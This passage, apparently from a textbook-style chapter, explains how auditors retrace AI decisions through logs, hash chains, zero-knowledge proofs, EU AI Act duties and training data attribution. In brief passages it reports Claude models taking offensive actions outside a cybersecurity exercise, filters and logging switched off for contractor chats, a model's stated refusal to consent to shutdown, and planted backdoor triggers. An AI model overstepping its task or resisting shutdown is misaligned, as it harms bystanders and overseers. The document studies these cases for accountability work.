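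Madsen and colleagues trained models of two designs, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, the reduction didn't grow with scale, and their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the amount of training differs too. The scaling experiments are better evidence of the layer's effect on performance, but they stop well short of the largest current models.

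The explanations are only as good as the concept names. In a test of 100 concepts, nine people tried to name each concept from the words most typical of the passages labelled with it. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their attempts and an incoherent list of words in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, other raters judged that the library's names fit about as well as human-written ones. Both tests concern the labels on the text, but the finished model may also use a concept to encode other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" would then be correct, but an auditor checking for discrimination would see nothing wrong. The layers below the bottleneck, which determine how active each concept is, remain as hard to interpret as those of any other language model.

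## Records that let an auditor retrace a decision

Suppose that on 3 March 2026 the bank refused the applicant with high debt and a flagged postcode, and the complaint reaches the auditor a year later, after the bank has retrained its model twice. To explain the refusal, the auditor first has to run the same computation again and get the same score.

### One refused loan, a year later

In the two-input model, this applicant scored 0.9 against a cut-off of 0.6. The application form contained neither "high debt" nor "flagged postcode", only a debt of €24,000 and an address. The bank's software counted any debt above €20,000 as high, and looked up the postcode in a list that the bank revises twice a year. Engineers call this conversion preprocessing. A full record of the refusal has eight parts:

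| Record | Contents for this loan | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Debt of €24,000 and the postcode, as the software received them | Did the bank judge the applicant on correct data? |
| Model version | Version 7, with its stored weights | Which learned rule produced the score? |
| Code version | The release of the software that ran the model | Did a software fault affect the result? |
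| Preprocessing | The €20,000 limit and the January 2026 list of postcodes | Which values did the model receive? |
| Threshold | 0.6 | Why did this score lead to a refusal? |
| Output | 0.9 | Does the rebuilt decision match the real one? |
| Human action | Who reviewed the case, what they saw and what they did | Did a person decide, or only the software? |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:12 | Which versions and lending rules applied? |

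Preprocessing is easy to overlook. Suppose the bank took the applicant's postcode off the list in July 2026 and kept no copy of the old list. An auditor later runs the correct model, version 7, with the correct input and threshold, but uses the current list. The result is f(1,0) = 0.5, which is below the cut-off, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the bank broke its own rule.

The stored output lets the auditor check the other records, because it can be recalculated from them. If the log has 0.9 and the auditor gets 0.5, at least one of the other records is wrong or missing. Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that engineers can make any system fully reproducible, even one that uses randomness, and that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice. Large neural networks can give slightly different scores on different hardware, so the auditor and the bank should agree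 on a tolerance before the rerun.

Logs often include too little detail about what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but miss breakdowns in how people delegate to a system and oversee it. An auditor learns little from an entry that an officer "confirmed" a loan refusal. If the log also shows that the officer confirmed it four seconds after the score appeared, without opening the application, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the model made the decision.

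None of the eight records shows who approved version 7 or which data the developers trained it on. Those facts belong to the version rather than to the loan, so the bank can record them once and have each log entry point to them. The auditor follows that pointer to check the approval criterion. If someone retrains the model and saves it under the same name, the pointer leads to the wrong record, so version names alone are not enough.

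### Following the data and the code

Data lineage is the record of where data came from and how it changed on the way to the model. Most developers keep their code in Git, a program that stores every past version and gives each one an identifier. Git handles large datasets poorly, so **DVC** (Data Version Control) stores the data elsewhere and puts a small file in Git with the dataset's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. DVC can do the same for the input and output of every step in the pipeline, the series of programs that turns raw data into a trained model. **MLflow** records each training run, including its settings, test scores and model file, and numbers the successive versions of a model.

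With these tools, the auditor can work backwards from the refusal. The decision log records the model version, MLflow links that version to its training run, and the run records the code version. The DVC file stored with that code contains the hash of the training data, so the auditor can retrieve the data and check that it is the right set. If postcode had disappeared from version 5 and come back in version 7, comparing the code of the two versions would show whether a developer restored it on purpose or a software update restored it by accident.

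mlinspect, a research tool, measures how each step changes the make-up of the data. Suppose people under 25 are 20% of the bank's past borrowers, but only 6% after a step deletes everyone with less than three years of employment history. Although the code doesn't refer to age, mlinspect can compare the proportions before and after the step and warn the developer.

The appliedAI Institute matches tools of this kind to the logging rules of the EU's AI Act. It says that experiment tracking lets an auditor trace a model back to its training data, and that a unique run identifier lets them reconstruct the whole process that generated the model. But the tools record only what passes through them. If an analyst corrects a few hundred labels in a spreadsheet before importing it, DVC will store the corrected file but no record of the corrections.

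Lineage also tends to stop at the edge of the organisation. If the bank bought the €24,000 figure from a credit bureau, its own records show what the bureau reported but not whether the applicant owed that amount. Bekavac and Mayer, who audited X's published code, cite work by Singh, Cobbe and Norval on "decision provenance", which calls for tracing data across both technical and organisational boundaries because inspecting the model is too narrow. For the loan, the bank would record which bureau file it used and when the file arrived, so that the auditor could ask the bureau about the figure.

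People have to write down why the bank chose 0.6 as its threshold and what it built the model for, because software can't record either. They do this in datasheets, model cards and the minutes of the committee that approved the model. Each document should name the version it describes, since a model card for version 5 may be wrong about version 7.

### Detecting later changes

A bank that faces a complaint has a motive to tidy its log. Hashes make this detectable. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one digit of a record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same one. A log can link its entries by including each hash in the next:

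hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ)

Here rₜ is the new entry, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. If someone edits entry 500 in a log of 10,000, its hash changes and so do the 9,500 that follow. The bank controls the log, so it could still recalculate all of these hashes. But if it sends the latest hash to an outsider every evening, the outsider can detect any later change to the entries up to that point.

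Hashes protect log entries only after they are made, so they protect false entries as well as true ones, and they can't help with events that were never logged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors had access to models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, without the usual blocking. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flagged exchanges. The only way to find those exchanges later was to go back to the raw transcripts, which Anthropic reviewed using a model. Keeping raw material can therefore make up for a failed log, but it also means storing a lot of personal data.

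### Proving facts about a secret model

The bank may accept that an auditor should check the refusal and still be unwilling to hand over version 7. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe how a bank could use one to show that its approved credit-risk model produced a given score:

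1. The bank converts the model into a circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Functions that don't fit this form become look-ups in a table of precomputed values.
2. It calculates a hash of the circuit, weights and tables and gives it to the auditor. The bank is now committed to this model, because any change would produce a different hash, but the auditor can't work out the weights from the hash.
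3. It commits to the approved inputs by hashing them in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until one is left. It can later prove that an input belongs to a set of 1,024 by supplying ten hashes.
4. It runs the model on one of the inputs and generates the proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof with a key that the bank supplies.

In symbols, the bank proves that it knows secret values w, the weights and the applicant's data, for which

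C(x, w) = y

C is the circuit, x holds the two public hashes, and y is the score. If the bank used different weights or misreported the score, the check would almost certainly fail.

Scaramuzza and colleagues timed proofs for a small neural network with about 7,800 weights and 24 inputs, trained on a public dataset of German credit applicants. On a desktop-class Apple computer, each proof took 0.74 seconds to generate and 0.15 seconds to check. Running the model without a proof takes 6.7 millionths of a second, so generating a proof takes roughly 100,000 times as long. Even so, a bank with a million applications a year could prove every score in about nine days on one such computer. The proof applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, and the rounding can change a score by up to a tenth of a percent. With a cut-off of 0.6, an applicant whose score is within 0.0006 of it might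 get a different decision from the rounded model than from the original.

A larger gap is that the proof covers only the model the bank committed to, and the bank could run a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which the software behaved differently during tests. One remedy they mention is special hardware that attests which program it is running. In the studies they cite, this at most roughly doubled the computation time, but the auditor has to trust the chip maker. Another remedy is to link every customer input and output in a hash chain tied to the committed model.

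With such a chain, the auditor can pick any past refusal and demand a proof that the committed model produces it from the logged input. The bank can't supply that proof if a substitute model refused someone the approved model would have accepted. The bank could log a false input, but applicants know their own debts and can check it. The proof wouldn't reveal a substitute that gave the same result as the approved model in that case. Proving only a random 1% of decisions would avoid most of the computation, but the loan in the complaint would then have only a 1% chance of having a proof, unless the auditor could request one afterwards.

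Proving things about language models takes far longer. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing proof systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. Their method checks samples of the computation, which cuts the time to milliseconds but gives weaker assurance.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove how a finished language model performs on a test. The auditor first decides what to measure and which results are acceptable. The company then commits to its weights, and only after that does the auditor reveal the test texts, so the company can't tune the model to pass. The measure could be a fairness gap:

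v = L(S₀) − L(S₁)

L is the model's loss on a set of texts, and the two sets might concern different groups of customers. Generating the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking them took under half a second. These times cover the main operations of the network, not a complete proof.

That method leaves out training by design, but ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), covers it. The company commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on them. If the melanoma classifier's developers had noted which training images showed ink, an auditor could learn how often ink appeared with each label without seeing the images. The difficulty is again the computing time. Liang and colleagues cite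 about 15 minutes per training step for Kaizen, another system, on a fairly small image network. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

The main benefit for the bank's auditor is more trustworthy query access. The auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and know that every answer came from the committed model. But the proof of the refused applicant's score would still be valid if the model had used branch to infer the neighbourhood.

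### Kroll's case for recording choices

Kroll argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody decided that it was fit for a purpose and had reasons for thinking so. He thinks policy should make those people state their assumptions, their choices and their grounds for considering the system adequate, instead of demanding an explanation of each output. His questions include who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice.

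An explanation of one output usually describes only a mechanism. It can also mislead, because explanation software produces a plausible account of a wrong answer as readily as of a right one, and people tend to trust answers that come from a machine. Kroll adds that giving each person an explanation doesn't address effects on whole groups, such as discrimination.

In the case of the refused loan, a Shapley share of 0.25 for postcode doesn't show whether the bank had a good reason to use it. The committee's minutes might show that its members knew postcode was closely related to ethnicity, saw a version of the model without it, and rejected that version because it predicted defaults slightly less well. A regulator could then dispute the choice with the people who made it. In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll derives a set of requirements for traceability from AI principles around the world.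 Under these requirements, records of how a system was built and what it did should connect to the goals of those who govern it. He finds gaps between the requirements and the available tools.

A complete record of choices can omit what the model learned, because nobody chose it. In Kroll's example, a lender's model could learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes and use clothing to judge creditworthiness. Kroll says validation should lead the lender to reject such a model, since wearing nice clothes doesn't make anyone creditworthy. If the data has a column for clothing, a reviewer will find it in the file. But if the model scores video interviews, there is no such column and no decision to record. Someone would have to examine the model, for instance by changing the clothes in the videos and seeing whether the scores change.

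Kroll would probably agree, since he calls for experiments and regular measurement of inputs and outputs, and accepts that explanations and design records can support each other. He objects to making an explanation of every output the main safeguard, but he doesn't claim that records are enough. *From Traceability to Justifiability* points out that a traced record doesn't establish whether the choices were justified. Kroll also warns that even good audit data doesn't create accountability if the authorities fail to act on it.

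His priorities make sense for finding out who is responsible and whether they had good reasons. They are less suited to the bank's criterion about neighbourhood, because a model can use branch in place of a deleted postcode without anyone deciding that it should. The file would show this only if one of the recorded tests covered it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires some records for high-risk systems, which include credit assessment systems and many medical devices. Article 11 covers the kind of record Kroll wants, requiring the provider (the organisation that develops the system or has it developed) to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include design choices, training data and testing. A 2026 amendment simplified the documentation duties for smaller companies, according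 to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

*Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act lists the minimum contents: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit models, and the appliedAI Institute notes the lack of specific guidance on which data to record. A bank might therefore log scores and times, believe that it complies, and still be unable to reconstruct its decision to refuse the loan because it didn't keep the old list of postcodes.

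Two further articles cover how long to keep the logs. Article 19 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*) applies to providers, and Article 26 (in the European Commission's *Article 26*) applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An employer that deleted its hiring tool's logs after six months could not reconstruct a rejection challenged in the eighth month, although a regulator might decide that six months was too short for a hiring tool. Banks keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, so the period for the refused loan depends largely on that law.

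As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. Credit models and other stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the delay: technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. When the bank refused the loan in March 2026, the AI Act did not yet require it to log anything, though banking or data protection law may have.

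### Transcripts of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, running code and filling in forms. If an agent refuses a loan application because it misread a document twenty steps earlier, a record of the last step isn't enough to explain the refusal. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes recording, at each decision point, the relevant state of the world, the options the agent considered, the one it took and why, and the results. It concedes that there may be no provably correct way to decide what is relevant. It also warns about privacy when an agent works for several people at once.

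*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) ranks records by what an auditor can do with them. It puts the AI Act's documentation and logs at the lowest level, where the auditor may be unable to recover the steps behind a decision. Most monitoring software already reaches the next level, an ordered list of steps. To find out which step caused the outcome, the auditor needs to rerun the agent with one action changed and every other random choice kept the same. Suppose a loan agent misreads a document and refuses an applicant. The auditor corrects the misreading, reruns the agent and gets an acceptance. If the agent also accepts the applicant in three out of ten reruns with nothing corrected, that single acceptance is weak evidence that the misreading caused the refusal.

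Anthropic used stored transcripts in a similar way in a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models, working on cybersecurity exercises, took offensive actions outside a simulation. Anthropic found that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, that the models kept to the exercise they had been given, that some tried to stop, and that none tried to conceal evidence. One possible excuse was that the model thought it was in a simulation, so the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that it was not and tested Claude Mythos 5 on the result. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic released the transcript so that others could repeat the analysis, which a written summary would not have allowed.

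If a bank stores its loan agent's transcripts but reads them only when a customer complains, the misreading behind the complaint may already have affected many other applicants. An auditor should therefore ask whether the bank kept the transcripts and when someone first reviewed each batch.

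## Tracing behaviour back to training data

The auditor can use the bank's files to trace the refused loan to version 7 of the model, and then to that version's training data. Suppose the data consists of 50,000 past loan records, 400 of which the bank bought from another lender, and that those 400 wrongly list many borrowers in flagged postcodes as defaulters. The auditor can use a lineage tool such as DVC to find out where the 400 records came from. The files do not show whether version 7 would have scored the applicant differently without those records, because nobody trained the model without them. The auditor can estimate this with training data attribution, which means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour.

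Knowing who supplied a training record doesn't tell you how much it affected the model, or vice versa. A bank may find, for example, that a record had a large effect and have no idea who supplied it.

An auditor who suspects the 400 loans could test them by deleting them and retraining the model. Without a specific suspicion, the auditor would have to retrain the model 50,000 times, leaving out a different loan each time, so most attribution methods estimate the effect of retraining instead.

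### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics for this purpose. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on example z. Training picks the θ with the smallest average loss over n examples. If one example z had a little extra weight ε, training would instead minimise

(1/n) × [ L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ) ] + ε × L(z, θ)

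At the old parameters the slope of the first part is zero, because they are at its minimum. If the parameters shift by a small amount δ, that slope becomes about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The extra term has a slope of about ε∇L(z, θ). The two slopes cancel at the new minimum, so δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Removing z takes away its weight of 1/n, which means ε = −1/n and

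δ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Multiplying this shift by the slope of the loss on a test case gives the influence of z on that case:

change in L(z_test, θ) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), measures how strongly and in which direction the removed example pulled on the parameters. The pull is small if the model already fits the example well. H⁻¹ accounts for how the other examples constrain the parameters, which move further in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. The first gradient converts the parameter shift into an effect on the case being examined.

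The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a model with one parameter, small enough to check the formula by hand. The mean is 4, which is the θ with the smallest average loss when L(z, θ) = ½(z − θ)². For z = 10 the gradient is θ − z = −6. Every example has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1. The formula gives

δ ≈ ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

and predicts that removing 10 will move the estimate from 4 to 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

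The prediction falls short because the formula treats the removal as a tiny change and leaves H at 1. Without the 10, three examples remain, each with its original weight of ¼, so the curvature is ¾. Dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the correct shift, −2. For a mean of n values, the predicted change is (n − 1)/n of the true one, so with 1,000 values the shortfall is only 0.1%.

The error grows with the size of the group removed. If the model were a mean, the formula would predict only half the true change when the auditor removed half the values, but would fall short by less than 1% when the auditor removed 400 loans out of 50,000. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to reduce this error, which brought predictions for groups closer to the true effects in linear models.

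The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but neither is usually true of a large neural network. Koh and Liang found that the formula's estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For neural networks, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, acknowledge that the estimates have matched the results of removing examples and retraining poorly. The formula describes how a model would respond close to its present parameters, so it could miss the effect of an example that led the network to reorganise during training. Retraining is also a noisy standard, because two runs on the same data can give different models, and the effect of a single example may be smaller than the difference between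 them.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. The auditor also needs a gradient for every training example, and each gradient is a list of a billion numbers.

**Approximate curvature** avoids storing the full Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian alone has 10¹² entries. The layer's gradient is built from products of two shorter lists, one for its inputs and one for its outputs, so K-FAC, the usual approximation, replaces the layer's Hessian with two matrices of a million entries each. Grosse and colleagues used a refined version, EK-FAC, to calculate influences for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

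**Projected gradients** are gradients compressed into much shorter lists of numbers. The software multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the products between gradients that the formula needs. It can then store the short lists in an index and compare any new query with all of them. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) did this with all 365 million passages in the training set of an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of their training data.

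Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, do more of the computation before a query arrives. For each training example they want to study, they continue training briefly with the example's weight slightly raised and again with it slightly lowered, and store both results. To attribute a later output, they run the query through the two altered models and compare the answers. This suits a company that wants to know how a few data sources influence many outputs. It would take a lot of computation for 50,000 separate loans, because each loan would need its own two training runs.

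Grosse and colleagues looked for the training text behind an assistant's statement that it did not consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with the statement, such as "continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared its theme, and the top one came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew not to leave. The influence on typical outputs was spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few, so an auditor may find that no single document is responsible for such a behaviour.

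### Scoring an attribution method by retraining

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, argue that looking through the top-ranked examples is a subjective and unreliable way to judge an attribution method. They propose the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests its predictions:

1. Draw m random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output f(Sⱼ) for the case in question.
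3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores τᵢ of the examples in the subset: g(Sⱼ) = Σ τᵢ.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

The correlation is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if it orders them at random. A test set's score is the average correlation over its cases.

In the example of the mean, each value's score is the change the formula attributes to its presence: −0.75 for 1, −0.5 for 2, −0.25 for 3 and 1.5 for 10. The four values form six pairs.

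| Training subset | Sum of scores | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | −1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2, 3 | −0.75 | 2.5 |
| 1, 10 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 2, 10 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 3, 10 | 1.25 | 6.5 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the LDS is a perfect 1. But the sums span a range of 2.5 and the means a range of 5, so the scores understate the differences by half. A high LDS therefore does not prove that the sizes of the differences are right.

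Adding up scores also assumes that examples act independently. If either of two identical loan records is enough to teach the model a rule, removing one changes nothing but removing both changes a lot, so separate scores for the two records cannot capture their combined effect.

Estimating the linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes 100 to 500 retrained models, according to Park and colleagues. Their method, TRAK, treats the network as approximately linear around its trained parameters and uses projected gradients from a few trained models. On two standard tasks, it matched a method that needs thousands of retrained models and ran 100 to 1,000 times as fast.

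Predicting the effect of a single example is much harder. On a small digit classifier, Ma and Nyarko's method had an LDS of 0.49, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.022 with the true effect of removing one example. The best alternatives they compared did no better. If the same holds for the bank's model, the auditor could reasonably report that a batch of loans influenced the score, but should be very reluctant to name one past borrower as the reason for a refusal.

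### Storing gradients with their sources

Most attribution tools run after training and go through all the data again to recompute its gradients. Nautiyal (2026) points out in *Traceprop* that training has already computed these gradients and discarded them. Traceprop compresses each gradient into a sketch as training produces it, collects the statistics for K-FAC in the same pass, and stores the sketch with the name of the source file, which links attribution to lineage. For the refused loan, an auditor could find which training rows had the most influence, which file they came from, and which steps had altered them.

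On a model with 1 billion parameters, this added 2.6% to training time, compared with 10.7% for the best configuration of LogIX, the strongest alternative. At 6.9 billion parameters, it added 11.3%, compared with 27.0% for LogIX. Both measurements come from fine-tuning, where developers adapt a finished model with a smaller amount of new data.

Nautiyal could measure attribution quality only on a small network, because the LDS requires so much retraining. On that network, Traceprop scored 0.641 and LogIX scored 0.639, a difference well within the margin of error. On a language model with 160 million parameters, no method scored above 0.07. Nautiyal's explanation is that a pretrained model already has most of the features it needs and hardly depends on any one fine-tuning example. A bank that fine-tunes a purchased model might find the same.

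Traceprop also failed to beat simple baselines at finding known faults. To detect wrongly labelled examples, it measured each example's influence on itself. In the basic version, this is the squared length of the example's gradient, so it ranked the examples exactly as gradient length did, and both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79. Correcting for curvature lowered this to 0.78. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples worked better than any version of attribution for detecting planted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

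Traceprop can export its results as a compliance record for Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, but a list of influential training rows is not one of the usage logs that the article covers. The bank might still want the list, since it shows which files to inspect first.

### Searching for similar text

A simpler way to connect an output with training data is to search the data for text that resembles it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that does this across trillions of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out how it works:

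1. Split the model's output into tokens.
2. Starting at each new word, look up the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. A sorted index of every position in the data makes this fast.
3. Adjust the ends of each match so that it doesn't cut a word in two.
4. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.

In a model's short biography of Celine Dion, one phrase that matched the training data was "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". Such a match proves that the wording was in the training data, which may be all an auditor needs in a dispute about copied or confidential text. However, the model might have given the same answer without that document.

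In the example of the mean, 3 is the value closest to the estimate of 4, but removing it moves the estimate only to 4.33. Removing 10, the value farthest from the estimate, moves it to 2. Similarly, if a sentence about a mortgage appears in a thousand of a language model's training documents, a search finds all of them, but deleting any one would probably change nothing.

Koh and Liang found a related failure in their digit classifier. Plain similarity suggested that every training image of a 7 helped the model recognise a particular test image of a 7. The influence formula identified some that made recognition worse, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

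Exact matching can miss the source as well. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name split the match into shorter pieces that appeared in many documents, so the true source often no longer ranked first for passages of more than 15 tokens.

### Tests on data of known origin

Search is nonetheless hard to beat at finding documents that state a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents they had written. When a single document stated each fact, TRAK ranked it first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, fewer than 10% of them appeared in TRAK's top 50. By the same measures, EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a standard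 search formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, did well throughout, partly because the invented names made the documents easy to find.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the model's confidence in its predictions. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p. When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, this factor shrinks the token's gradient to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, even if that token states the fact. Saturated heat maps fail in a similar way. Yu and colleagues changed the loss to remove the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

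They then tested the changed loss on real facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. With TRAK, the largest deletion reduced the model's factual accuracy by 40%, up from 8%. This is better evidence than the retrieval scores because it shows that the documents affected the model.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the filtered one got wrong, then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. For one grammatical pattern, as in "There are few cars", up to 86% came from that set. The highest share for facts was 35%.

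Part of the gap may come from how models learn facts rather than from the attribution. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, most of the influential sentences mentioned only one of the two places. Those sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, since filtering out the sentences about a fact often failed to remove it from the model. On Wikipedia data, filtering lowered accuracy by just 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

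Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) had even better records in *From Behavior to Provenance*. They studied a model that makes predictions from tables, as the bank's does, and trained it entirely on 5,000 artificial tasks. The program that generated the tasks recorded how it made each one, including whether it had added a shortcut, missing values or a shift between the training and test cases. They could therefore compare the attribution scores for each group of tasks with the group's known origin and with the effect of removing it and retraining the model.

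Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence-function scores lowered the model's area under the ROC curve on 22 real datasets by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring 5% raised it by 0.003. The highest-scoring tasks therefore mattered more than most, though the effect is small and the average for random removal comes from only four runs.

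In one test of reliance on shortcuts, checking whether a method found the known source of the behaviour was a poor substitute for removing the data it ranked highest and retraining. Bouadi and colleagues compared influence functions with TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training. Tasks with a shortcut were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole collection, and 1.60 times as common in the influence functions' top 5%, so TracIn looked better at finding them. But when the researchers removed the highest-ranked shortcut tasks and retrained, removing those chosen by influence functions had a larger effect than removing those chosen by TracIn.

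Similarity did worst. Removing the 10% of tasks that the model represented most like the real ones slightly improved its performance, whereas removing 10% at random reduced it. The bank's auditor has good reason to suspect the purchased batch if nearly all the most influential loans come from it, but that doesn't yet show that the batch caused the high score.

### Reinforcement learning

Many language models also learn by reinforcement, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. These answers, called rollouts, are the training data. Nautiyal's *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tests whether attribution can find the rollouts from which a model learned a planted habit.

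Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A few supervised examples introduced the link, and a bonus reward for some early rollouts then strengthened it. The true cause of the behaviour was known from a closely matched earlier experiment, in which removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number at random had no effect.

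The attribution methods mostly detected which stages of training changed the model a lot. Among rollouts from those stages, they did no better than chance, because the software had stored only one gradient for all the rollouts in a step. Overall, between 38% and 42% of the rollouts they ranked highest were the right ones, more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking the rollouts by gradient length alone, which uses no information about the habit, did about as well, and beat every attribution method in two of the three runs.

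Computing a separate gradient for each rollout gave unstable results. After correcting for how fluent each answer was, Nautiyal found a signal in two of the three runs. When one of those two models generated a new set of answers, its signal was no longer distinguishable from chance. An auditor who ran the test only once could have confidently reported either a signal or no signal. The gradients of the trigger word pointed in the right direction in all three runs, so scoring parts of an answer may work better than scoring whole answers.

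*RL-IF* (2026) reports better results for a different problem. Its method predicted how removing batches of experience would change the performance of simulated walking robots, and clearly outperformed TracIn. The two results don't conflict, because predicting overall performance doesn't require separating one behaviour from everything else the model learned at the same time.

### A model that names its own sources

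Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, avoid gradients by training a language model to report its sources. They give each dataset a tag and train the model on two versions of every example, one with the ordinary question and answer and one with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Developers can later add the marker to a question to get an answer with a tag. They can also put a tag in the prompt to make the model refuse questions related to that dataset.

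With five datasets and two base models, DebugLM's tag identified the correct dataset for about 96% of test questions on average, compared with 57% to 58% for BM25 search. A small classifier trained to predict the dataset from the text reached 98% to 99%. The classifier had no access to the language model's parameters, so its success suggests that the datasets were easy to tell apart by their contents.

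Mo and colleagues argue that the model has learned more than style. When they turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, the tags remained accurate, while methods that match the text of the answer became much less accurate. However, some questions identify the dataset regardless of how the model answers, because one dataset consists entirely of facts about invented authors. Mo and colleagues did not remove a dataset and retrain the model to see whether the tagged behaviour disappeared, so the tags show which dataset an answer is associated with, but not whether the model needed that dataset to give it.

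The bank could use such tags for its chat assistant. If an answer that steers a customer towards the bank's own mortgage carries the tag for old sales scripts, the developers can check those scripts first. They would have to add the tags during training, because the method doesn't work on a finished model. An auditor should also check who did the tagging, since Mo and colleagues warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

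## From a suspicious explanation to a confirmed cause

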